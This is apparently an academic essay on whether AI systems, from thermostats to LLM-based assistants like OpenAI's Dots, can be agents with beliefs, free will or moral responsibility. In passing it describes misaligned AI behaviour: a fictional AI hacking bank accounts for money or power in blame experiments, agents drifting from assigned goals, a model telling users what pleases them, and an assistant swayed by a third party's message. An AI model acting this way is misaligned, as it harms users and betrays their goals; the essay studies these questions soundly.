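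Her argument concerns self-government and moral responsibility. She considers eight meanings of "autonomy" and finds only two relevant to moral agency, namely governing oneself and responding to reasons. She sets aside the independence that Floridi and Sanders rely on, because tornadoes also move without human help.

Part of Véliz's case is out of date. She wrote that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. But if the user tells the calendar assistant that the supplier has already travelled 300 miles for Thursday's meeting, it may well keep the meeting. Véliz could reply that the supplier's journey still doesn't matter to the assistant. That may be true, but her argument then depends on the assistant's lack of feeling and gets no support from its behaviour.

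### The functionalist reply

Semler imagines a team that can give a robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, so there is nothing it is like to be the robot. She argues that the robot could still be a moral agent. It would need to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding, and in her view none of these requires experience.

Her argument about action starts from ordinary mental states. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, which helps explain why she takes her passport to Zurich, but having this belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she need not feel any longing for it. These states matter to the argument because they are available for reasoning and for guiding behaviour, as a zombie's would be too.

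These examples show that a particular belief or desire can be unfelt. But Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious, and perhaps their unfelt states count as beliefs and desires only because they belong to someone who can feel. Semler replies in effect that the popular theories of belief don't include this condition. They define beliefs by what they represent, by the behaviour they help us interpret or by what they cause. Her opponents therefore need to explain what feeling adds, although a popular theory can still be wrong.

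Véliz's argument is strongest when applied to pain, but someone can understand why it is wrong to cause a feeling she has never had. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and a surgeon with this condition could still understand why she mustn't operate without an anaesthetic. She has presumably felt fear and grief, though, and we have no comparable example of someone who has never felt anything.

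Formosa and colleagues take a middle position. They don't rule out that future machines could have a limited form of moral agency without being conscious, but they hold that only conscious beings can be moral patients, meaning beings that can be wronged. An unconscious machine might therefore have duties to its owner even though its owner has none to it.

### Could a car have free will?

Johnson's claim that computers behave from necessity raises the question of free will directly. List sets three conditions for it:

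- Intentional agency: the system acts on beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, while a sleepwalker who breaks a vase does not. List applies the same ones to machines. As with agency, he treats a successful explanation in terms of choice as evidence of free will, not as what free will is.

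Causal control is the easiest condition to test. Suppose a self-driving car brakes for a cyclist at a junction, and an engineer finds an internal state that seems to represent a cyclist ahead. For that state to be the difference-making cause, two things must be true:

1. If the car had not been in that state, it would not have braked.
2. If it had been in that state in other, similar circumstances, it would also have braked.

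The engineer could test the state by suppressing it and then, separately, replaying the scene in light rain with the state intact. The state passes if the car drives on in the first case and still brakes in the second. The exact low-level state fails, as in the case of the committee member who raises his arm to vote. If the cyclist had worn a red coat instead of a blue one, many of the numbers in the car's computer would have been different, but the car would still have braked. The supposed representation would also fail the second condition if the car braked for anything striped and the cyclist happened to be wearing a striped jersey, because the car would then ignore a cyclist in plain clothes.

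The requirement of alternative possibilities seems harder to meet, because a deterministic program can do only one thing from any exact state. List argues that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose the car is approaching an amber light, and four exact states of its computer fit the description "believes the light is amber, wants to arrive on time, wants to avoid a collision". From three of them the program brakes, and from the fourth it drives on. Both outcomes are therefore possible given the car's beliefs and goals, even though only one is possible given its exact state. List argues that possibility at the level of beliefs and goals is what matters for free will, because we explain choices by beliefs and goals.

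A tossed coin also has two possible outcomes at one level and only one at the level of physics, but it fails List's first condition because it has no beliefs or goals. A reliable car is a harder case for him. If its engineers improve the program so that it brakes from all four states, the car seems to lose its alternatives, and making it safer would have taken away its free will.

List would resist this conclusion, because he thinks free choices can be predictable. He dislikes alcohol and always orders something else, but he says the choice is still up to him. He also thinks Martin Luther, who reportedly said "I can do no other", could have renounced his views, though only by abandoning his values. Saying that the reliable car "could have driven on" then seems to mean little more than that driving on was one of the options it evaluated. A simple chess computer also evaluates options, and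 List denies it free will only because we can explain its behavior just as easily without mentioning choice. Someone who finds this sense of "could" too weak will not think either machine has free will.

The car waits for someone to give it a destination, but List doesn't think this matters. He compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also distinguishes free will from consciousness and moral responsibility. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense but largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. A car that met his conditions would therefore have intentional agency, with choice and control, but that alone would not make it blameworthy.

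List doesn't claim that any existing AI system has free will. According to List's paper, Martela went further in 2025, arguing that agents built on language models already have "functional free will", which he distinguished from "physical free will". List agrees with the general approach but rejects the distinction because it could make functional free will sound second-rate. He thinks there is only one kind of free will, which belongs to agents rather than to their physical parts.

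### An agent that only wants cheese

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that no agent built on reinforcement learning can be truly morally responsible. An agent whose reward function gives 10 points for cheese and nothing for grapes might end up with grapes by accident, or because it hasn't yet learned where the cheese is. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always go for cheese. It also can't learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. Likewise, an agent rewarded for something bad and not for something good can't knowingly and competently do the good thing, or learn to want to, so Sripada concludes that it isn't responsible for the bad things it does.

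He considers several possible solutions. Putting the agent in a more complicated world doesn't change its reward function, and making some of its choices random only makes it less predictable. Its designers could let it select its own reward function, but it would need a higher-order reward function to select by, and that one would be fixed. They could reward it for doing whatever morality requires, and it might then reason its way to better principles. But an agent rewarded for serving its own selfish interests could follow the same reasoning without being motivated by it.

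Philosophers have long argued that nobody is responsible for anything, either because the distant past and the laws of nature determine what we do or because we aren't responsible for the preferences we act on. Sripada says his argument needs neither premise. It doesn't mention determinism, but a fixed reward function seems to excuse the agent only if responsibility requires some say over one's deepest aims, which is close to the second premise. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, excuses machines on the more familiar ground that designers predetermine their beliefs and desires. Sripada's argument applies whether the reward function comes from a designer or from biology. In his view, if humans are also reinforcement learners, which he regards as an open empirical question, they aren't truly responsible either.

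List's remarks about Luther suggest a reply. A mother who loves her son may be unable to starve him knowingly and competently, given what she cares about most, but few people would say that she therefore deserves no credit for feeding him. If someone can deserve praise despite being unable to act against their deepest aims, it isn't obvious that the same inability exempts them from blame.

Sripada's argument also fits real machines less well than it fits the cheese-seeker. The conclusion that only one choice is possible holds for an agent that has learned perfectly what its actions are worth. The game-playing agent hadn't learned this accurately, so its reward function didn't determine what it pursued. It had earned its rewards by collecting the coin, but it ran to the right-hand end of the level instead.

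### Whom people blame

Most people judge machines without any theory of free will. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments with British and American participants, who read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the AI and its user each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. The ratings for the AI and the user didn't have to add up to 100.

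In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In the low-autonomy version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the medium version, she only tells it to make money, and it decides to hack the accounts. In the high version, the AI also chooses the goal, because it wants money to gain power.

| AI's autonomy | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
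|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Carro and Lagnado suggest that the AI's autonomy explains the pattern. But the user's request also changes between the first two versions, from a crime to something innocent, and that alone could explain why people blamed her less. Between the medium and high versions, the AI becomes much more autonomous while the user stays innocent, and the ratings hardly change. Autonomy may still matter, but perhaps only up to the point where the AI chooses the illegal means itself.

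The third experiment swapped the roles, with an AI giving the instructions and a human doing the hacking. A human who hacked accounts on an AI's explicit orders received a blame rating of about 87, compared with the 47 an AI had received for doing the same on a human's orders. Carro and Lagnado think participants saw the AI as less able to refuse. If so, participants applied something like List's second condition, since they blamed the hacker less when it seemed to have no alternative.

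The experiments measure what people attribute, and Carro and Lagnado call them descriptive, not normative. An average blame rating of 74 is therefore not evidence that the AI deserved blame. Participants also thought the AI in the medium version could foresee the losses better than its user could (69 against 42), but the AI was fictional, so their answers show what they assume about AI systems, not what any system can foresee. Finding out whether an attribution is warranted would require examining a real system, for instance by testing whether its representations made the difference to what it did. Whether it also deserved blame would depend on the disputed questions about moral understanding and consciousness.

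Unwarranted attributions can still have consequences, because courts often rely on common sense when they decide who caused a harm. In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado retold the medium story with the AI divided into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. Participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the model (78 against 69). The user's average rating as a cause was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI system. She made the same request in both versions, so a company or a customer might be able to halve the customer's apparent part in a harm just by describing the software in more detail.

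## Whether language models and the agents built from them act, from 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and philosophers were soon debating whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. If they do, they may well act in Davidson's sense. But "the AI" can refer to several things, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

### Four candidates

OpenAI launched personal assistants called Dots in September 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and appears as a fuzzy, colourful character that its user can name. Suppose Omar asks his Dot, Pip, to find his daughter a swimming class, and Pip books one. At least four things might be the agent in this case.

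| Candidate | What it is | What changes while it works |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | The numbers that training fixed, identical for every user | Nothing |
| One conversation | A run of the network on one growing text | The text |
| The character | Pip, with its name and cheerful manner | Whatever the text implies about Pip |
| The whole program | One or more networks, with memory files, tools and the code that connects them | The files, and things outside the program |

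In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) rules out the model as an abstract type from being the agent, because abstract things don't cause anything. He treats a running copy as the agent, though he thinks there may be a case for counting each chat session as a separate one. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the program around the model a "harness" and point out that the whole system may have abilities that the model lacks. For example, language models coordinated badly in the cooperative card game Hanabi until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

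Dots make it hard to accept the network, the conversation or the character as the agent. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI now sends a Dot's tasks to different underlying models, some of which need less computing power. If the network were the agent, Omar might have one agent for the swimming class and another for his groceries, even though his Dot, Pip, kept track of both. A single conversation is too short to be the agent, since Omar can talk to Pip in ChatGPT and carry on with the same Dot in Slack. The character is too superficial, since Omar could rename Pip and ask it to be gruff, and the search for a class would continue as before.

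The whole program is therefore the best candidate for the agent that pursues Omar's goals from week to week. However, each conversation could instead be a short-lived agent that leaves notes for the next. A hospital ward looks after a patient through several changes of shift because the nurses leave notes for one another, and most people would say that the nurses are the agents.

### A party in Smallville

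In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated village of language-model agents, one of which had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) uses this agent as its main example of an artificial system with beliefs and desires.

1. *Goal.* The researchers wrote her a short description in English that covered her job, her relationships and her goals, including the party.
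2. *Observation.* As she moved around the village, the program put what she could see into words and added it to a file, her memory stream.
3. *Selection.* The file soon became long, so the program had the language model score each memory for importance and judge which ones were relevant.
4. *Reflection.* The model drew general conclusions from these memories, for instance about her relationships.
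5. *Planning.* The model wrote a plan for the day. The program saved it in the same file and carried it out, and the model revised it if something unexpected happened.

She went round the village inviting people and asking what they would like to do at the party, and she worked their answers into her plans.

If anything in Smallville wanted a party, it was the whole program that ran the villager hosting it, not the language model alone. The model, GPT-3.5, did the reasoning both for her and for the other villagers, who had different goals. If the program had deleted her memory stream every night, she might have invited the same neighbours again each morning. If it had called the model only once, it would have produced only a plan.

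Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent believes something when a sentence to that effect is in its memory stream, and desires something when the file contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". They then check this against the main theories of belief, including dispositionalism and interpretationism. Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Interpretationism covers views like Dennett's. The party planner is a good candidate for having beliefs and desires on both theories, because it is hard to explain what connects her dozens of conversations without mentioning the party. She is a weaker candidate if beliefs or desires require feelings. On Eric Schwitzgebel's theory, for instance, an agent with the right behaviour and no experiences would be a borderline believer.

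McDermott's warning about programmers' labels implies that a sentence in a file isn't a desire just because it contains the word "desire". It matters how the sentence affects the agent's behavior, and the other villagers show how much this can vary. Park and colleagues report that the planner invited twelve residents and five came. Four of the other seven told her they were interested but made no plan to go, so by Bratman's standard they never intended to.

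Another objection is that a paper diary can also contain the words "party, five o'clock" and guide someone's whole day, yet the diary doesn't want anything. But the memory stream doesn't have to want a party for the agent to want one. Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argued that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's memory if he consults it reliably. The memory stream could likewise be part of the agent, as long as the rest of the system uses it as an agent would.

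### What a network can learn from lists of moves

The sentence "the café is empty" helps the party planner only if the language model responds to it sensibly. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They answer yes to the first question and leave the second open.

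Their main evidence about representation comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data contained sequences such as "F5 D6 C3" but no boards or rules, yet the network learned to continue the lists with legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board.

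A powerful enough probe might have computed the board from traces of the earlier moves, even if the network had not. To rule this out, the researchers changed the network's internal activity to represent a slightly different position. The network then began to predict moves that were legal in that position, which showed that it was using the information. Van Duijn and colleagues add that a later team could read the board with much simpler probes by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

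Sceptics often doubt that language models have beliefs, because training rewards a model for predicting the next word, not for being right about the world. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply that beliefs may help with prediction. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, not for having true beliefs, but those who were right about where the lions were had more offspring. Similarly, a model that represents some physics will be better at predicting the next word of a physics textbook. This argument explains why a model might have beliefs, but doesn't show that it does. Levinstein and Herrmann also criticise attempts to find such beliefs. They tested probes meant to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true, and found that the probes could fail when "not" was added to a sentence.

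There is also evidence of planning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model had "rabbit" active as a possible ending for the second line before it wrote any of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". It was therefore choosing earlier words to suit a later one, which is a small case of acting on a plan. This is also the kind of evidence Davidson would want, because the internal state affected what the model wrote.

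Other networks represent the world much less accurately. One network was trained on taxi rides in Manhattan and could predict a driver's next turn almost perfectly. When Keyon Vafa and colleagues forced it to take detours, its performance collapsed, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions contained impossible streets and flyovers. In 2025 the same researchers trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but the force law it had implicitly learned wasn't Newton's and didn't carry over to new problems.

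Training data seem to explain much of the difference. Othello networks trained on random games passed Vafa's tests of coherence, but one trained on championship games did not. Random games reach many odd positions, most of which good players avoid, just as taxi drivers avoid inefficient routes.

An agent can have a bad map. A driver who sets off for a street he wrongly believes exists is still acting. The problem is more serious if a network has no single map, only local habits that contradict each other. It may then have no definite belief about a street, and so no belief to explain its turns.

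### Marion Starlight

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that language models are like libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people know without knowing anything. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), call a version of this view "bibliotechnism" and begin by defending it. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because somebody wrote the original. Language models write new sentences, but the words come from human texts and the models are sensitive to what makes those texts intelligible, so the new sentences can also inherit their meaning from those texts.

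This defence doesn't work for new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person, and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from existing texts, because nobody had used it for him. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

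Someone who thinks that models have no intentions has to find another source for the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four:

- *The people who rated the model's answers during training.* Models without this training could probably do the task well enough too.
- *The model's creators.* One team might build a model for conversation and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.
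- *The user.* A random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- *The reader.* A frog might evolve a croak that sounds like "rain" and make it only on nights before rain. Listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be using the English word.

They regard the last as the most promising, and don't claim to have refuted it.

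The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name for Robespierre. An interpretationist can accept this if beliefs, desires and intentions explain the model's behaviour accurately, over a wide range of cases and without too much work. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. It will say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full account of the network's calculations would explain these answers, but nobody could use it to predict the next one. We can predict it quickly if we assume the model believes that Lu is a French history professor. This method still works if the model invents a detail, such as that Lu teaches at Harvard, because we can then predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model contradicted itself about everything, the method would fail and, on this view, the model would have no beliefs.

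Lederman and Mahowald stress how little this requires. Spiders and fish may have beliefs by the same standard. The example also doesn't show whether the model chose Robespierre first and then described him, or wrote one plausible detail after another until only Robespierre fitted. An intention would explain the description only in the first case. Researchers could look for a state that represents Robespierre before the first detail appears, like the one they found for "rabbit" before the second line of the couplet.

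### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in the opposite direction. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone around her can see what it is and assumes that she means the cricket bat, but what she said still seems false. Her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, determines which kind of bat she was talking about.

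Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the meaning of all words, not just ambiguous ones, depends on a speaker's intentions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, so it matters which one the speaker intends to speak. She can't mean whatever she likes, since she has no reason to expect Canadians in Toronto, for example, to think of a car. But the same marks or sounds could belong to any number of possible languages, and without a speaker's intentions nothing would determine which one. They argue that language models have no such intentions, partly because the models learn from text alone and so have no information about the things words refer to. They conclude that the models' outputs are meaningless, though people can still learn from them.

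Both papers connect reference with intention, but they argue in opposite directions. Lederman and Mahowald start from the judgment that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, and treat this as a reason to take the model's intentions seriously. Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from the claim that the model has no intentions, and conclude that the name refers to nobody. The choice between them depends on which starting point is more secure, and the second isn't secure at all if interpretationists are right about what intentions are.

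Agents with tools make an interpretationist's case easier to argue. Suppose a household assistant reports that a bat is stuck in the window and then contacts a wildlife rescue service. We can predict that it would contact the service if by "bat" it meant the animal, but not if it meant sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the message to the rescue service is also meaningless. But their point about learning only from text no longer fits many current models, which also learn from images. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets some feedback from the world about the word "delete", although, as van Duijn and colleagues note, this feedback mostly arrives as more text.

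Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, their argument applies only to intentional agency, not to minimal agency. Brooks's robot Herbert, for example, collected drink cans without meaning anything by what it did.

### One desire or many

Frankish thinks language models have many beliefs but only one desire. He uses Dennett's intentional stance because he wants to give them the benefit of the doubt. He tested ChatGPT by asking whether the novelist Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go if she wants to see the town where he married. Only someone who credited the model with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, could have predicted its answers. The model wasn't perfectly reliable, and in another trial it answered Paris.

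Dennett's method attributes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. A language model doesn't need anything, so Frankish sees no reason to say it wants to inform, warn or comfort anyone. He proposes that it wants only to play the "chat game", in which the player gives a cooperative reply to whatever text arrives. Similarly, a chess computer wants to play chess but doesn't want the prize money. On this view, ChatGPT's reply to Frankish about where Balzac married was a move in the chat game, not an attempt to inform him.

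If we knew only what people said, we couldn't rule out that they were playing the chat game too. Frankish answers that people also do many other things, and explaining their words and actions together requires a wider range of desires. A woman who says she is thirsty, for example, also walks to the tap. This distinguishes people well from the chatbots he was discussing, but less well from Pip. If Pip writes that the Tuesday class is full and then books the Thursday one, a desire to chat doesn't explain the booking.

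Frankish could say that Pip plays an "assistant game", in which bookings and payments are also moves. He already allows for further desires that serve the main one. But then Pip would have a fairly rich set of desires: to find a class, to keep within Omar's budget and to avoid the day of his daughter's piano lesson, all because it wants to play the assistant game. Pip's lack of needs can't rule these desires out, since Frankish attributes a desire to the chess computer, which needs nothing. His remaining argument is that Pip's desires all depend on one that its designers trained into it, which is an objection to self-government more than to agency.

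### Playing a role

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested describing a chatbot as playing a role, and used the game of Twenty Questions to explain why. A person who says "I'm thinking of an object" has normally chosen one, but a chatbot may not have. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, it might say "a teapot". If the user regenerates that reply, it might say "a lampshade", which also fits its earlier answers. It would therefore be wrong to say that it had been thinking of a teapot all along.

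This is a good reason not to take a chatbot's reports about itself at face value. The reason applies less to newer models that write out private reasoning before they reply. Such a model can record the teapot as its choice in that reasoning at the start, and if the program keeps the reasoning, the model should name the teapot every time.

It is also unclear how describing a model as role-playing would show that nothing acts. People play roles intentionally, so if the model is literally playing one, it is already an agent. If the description is only a metaphor, it leaves open whether an agent is producing the character. Some performances also have ordinary results. An actor who works as a waiter to prepare for a part still serves customers. Likewise, when Pip pays for the swimming class, Omar's money is spent, even if Pip's enthusiasm for swimming is only part of the character.

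### Answers that change with the question

Shanahan and others also point out that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because it is hard to see such a system as using various means to reach one goal. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Someone who understood the cipher would find the unlikely sentence only a little harder. Reasoning models do far better on such tasks, though the probability of the answer still affects them.

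Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. The first is that each session is a different agent. A session that plays chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another session wrote yesterday. This explains differences between sessions, but not changes of goal within one. The second is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and that when it gives two people opposite answers, it is telling at least one of them something it doesn't believe. That could be true, but "pleasing the user" can explain almost any answer after the fact. The explanation would need to predict which answer each user will get.

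In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues measured how well agents keep to a goal within a session. They gave agents a goal in a simulated trading task and then exposed them to pressure from competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest version of the task. All the models drifted to some extent, and drifted more as the text grew longer and they began to repeat patterns in it. This drift is weak evidence against agency, because people can also gradually forget why they started a job. The best agent's result is fairly strong evidence that a goal can keep guiding an agent's behavior for a long time, at least within one session.

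The experiments on coherent preferences and on goal-directedness in mazes gave similarly mixed results. Most of the evidence about agents still comes from their behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues surveyed the research and found hardly any studies of what happens inside a model while it works as an agent. The maze experiment is one of the few exceptions. The finding about "rabbit" shows planning over one line of verse, but doesn't establish that a similar state guides a coding agent through hours of work.

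### Assistants that start work themselves

Goldstein and Levinstein regard coding agents as striking new evidence of dispositions to act, because the agents divide a large job into parts and try another approach when a plan fails. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, brought agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

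Personal assistants do less demanding work, but they don't always wait for a request. Forlini reports that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without being asked, using whatever accounts the user has connected. In December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. Keverenge notes that a Dot can also monitor a project and suggest or complete the next step after the user has closed the chat, though it asks for approval before sensitive actions. Parvez (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that Dots and Meta's rival assistant can both access calendar events. Ordinary products can now find that a supplier's meeting is in the way and offer to cancel it.

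These products undermine the arguments that relied on passivity. A language model can now do things before anybody types a question, and its output is no longer limited to text for people to read. One of Goldstein and Levinstein's reasons for doubt, that agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, doesn't apply to an assistant that carries context from one application to another.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, give a useful measure of how much has changed. They hold that things are "up to" an agent, as it is up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table. What the agent does must always depend on its surroundings, on the range of things it can do and on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, and its actions must change these in turn. They concluded that the language models of the time weren't agents, but that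 a memory like the one in Smallville, combined with tools for laboratory work, might produce one. Pip has much of what they asked for. It remembers that Omar's daughter disliked the last instructor, it can use new applications when Omar connects them, and its bookings change what it has to deal with next week. Whether anything is up to Pip is less clear, because Omar and OpenAI set most of its goals.

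Arguments that language models aren't agents because they perform poorly were never very strong, and they have also become weaker. Errors count against agency only when they are so frequent or disorganised that no set of beliefs and goals makes sense of the behaviour, which is becoming harder to say of a system that finishes a day's work. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil treated made-up answers as one sign that language models weren't yet agents, but people are agents even though they misremember things and invent explanations.

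Several objections don't depend on how well Pip performs. Searle would deny that the sentences in Pip's files mean anything to Pip. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could drop their point about learning from text and still say that nothing in the way networks work amounts to an intention. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that Pip does nothing to produce or sustain itself. Goldstein and Levinstein's other doubts also remain, namely that users specify an agent's goals, and that its training, its hidden instructions and its user's requests may conflict without any clear order of priority.

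Experiments could do more to resolve that last doubt than the others. Suppose Omar's instructions are to save money, the swimming school sends a message urging Pip to buy the expensive course, and Pip's training inclines it to agree with whoever wrote last. If Pip buys the cheap course whatever order the messages arrive in, and looks for another school when the cheap course is full, then the goal of saving Omar money explains what it does. If its choice depends on which message came last, it still acts in the minimal sense, but there may be no fact about what it wanted.

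## Degrees of agency, and whether agency unifies the philosophy of AI

Pip, the assistant that booked a swimming class for Omar's daughter, is an agent on some accounts of agency but not others. A thermostat also counts as an agent on some accounts, though fewer. Many philosophers and AI researchers have therefore stopped looking for a single yes-or-no test and instead describe how much of each relevant capacity a system has.

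Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early argument for doing this. He thought that no AI system has agency if agency requires beliefs and desires that arise within the system itself, and that every AI system has it if it requires only the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the second claim, because Longin credits a program with norms of its own when its programmers have merely given it an error to minimise. But his complaint still holds, because a test that every AI system passes, or that every one fails, can't distinguish a robot vacuum cleaner from a language model.

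Longin proposed a single scale with steps between the two extremes. Such a scale is awkward when systems differ in several ways. A self-driving car does more without help than a chatbot, but a chatbot can handle far more subjects, and it isn't obvious which should rank higher.

### Five dimensions

Dung avoids this problem by giving each system five scores, which together make up its agency profile:

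- Goal-directedness: the system aims for certain states in many situations and keeps to them when something disturbs it. A pocket calculator fails because there is no state that it seeks out or maintains. For a high score, the system must choose actions by working out the value of their outcomes.
- Autonomy: the system starts behaving without someone prompting it. For a high score, it must also rely more on what it has learned than on what its designer or its genes supplied. This is a kind of independence, not self-government.
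- Efficacy: the system's behaviour affects the world without someone else carrying it out. The score is zero if a person has to do the acting, low if a person supervises and corrects the system, and high if it acts on the physical world without help or monitoring.
- Planning: the system has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others later. Longer plans earn a higher score.
- Intentionality: the system acts for reasons, which for Dung probably requires beliefs and an ability to reflect on those reasons.

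The other dimensions of agency depend on goal-directedness. A robot that picked its movements at random would start by itself and knock things over without help, but its independence would serve no goal. Dung therefore says that a system without any goal-directedness isn't an agent.

Dung comments on bacteria and on ChatGPT, but not on thermostats or the assistants of 2026. His criteria give roughly these scores:

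| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Low | Low | High | None | None |
| Thermostat | Low | Low | High | None | None |
| Text-only chatbot, 2023 | Low | None | None | None or low | Probably none |
| Personal assistant, 2026 | Probably high | Medium | Low to high | High | Disputed |

The chatbot scores zero for autonomy because it waits for a prompt, even though it learned nearly everything it can do. Its training on human feedback may have taught it a little about which replies lead to later rewards, but it retains nothing between conversations. Pip compares classes by price and day, starts some of its work unprompted, and carries out long tasks. Its efficacy is low while Omar approves every payment and rises when he stops. It is still unclear whether Pip has beliefs, and so could act for reasons.

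On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Pip therefore has more agency than ChatGPT did in 2023. But while Omar is supervising Pip, it can't be ranked against a bacterium, because the bacterium has higher efficacy and Pip scores higher on planning. And if ChatGPT couldn't plan at all in 2023, a thermostat has more agency than it did. This sounds absurd, but Dung can reasonably reply that he is measuring agency, not intelligence. ChatGPT could only have explained how to keep a room warm, whereas a thermostat can do it all night without anyone's help.

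More worryingly, the bacterium and the thermostat rank equally. A finer scale would separate them, since a bacterium seeks and avoids many things and a thermostat regulates only temperature. But enactivists think the important difference is that the bacterium's goals are its own, and none of the five dimensions measures that.

Adding dimensions also makes it harder to say that one system is more of an agent than another. If scores were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two systems would beat the other on all *n* dimensions would be

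2 × (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>

which is 1 in 16 for five dimensions and 1 in 64 for seven. Real scores aren't independent, so clear rankings are more common than this, but "increasingly agentic" is often an incomplete description unless the speaker says in what respect.

### Profiles for regulators

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, built a profile to help people decide how closely to supervise AI systems. After comparing seven definitions from computer science, they chose four dimensions, autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each with levels from 0 to 5. They leave out intentionality because a robot can cross a room without having anything like a person's beliefs about it. Goal complexity covers much of what Dung calls planning. At level 1 the system pursues one goal fairly directly, and at level 4 it balances many sub-goals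 that may each be difficult. Generality is a new dimension that measures how many kinds of task the system can do.

Their levels of efficacy combine how much a system can change with where it can change it. For any system that does more than observe, their scheme amounts to

efficacy = impact + environment

where impact is 1, 2 or 3, and environment is 0 for a simulation, 1 if people have to carry out what the system suggests, and 2 for the physical world. A warehouse robot with limited powers scores 1 + 2 = 3, the same as a program with complete control of a simulated city (3 + 0).

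They scored four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

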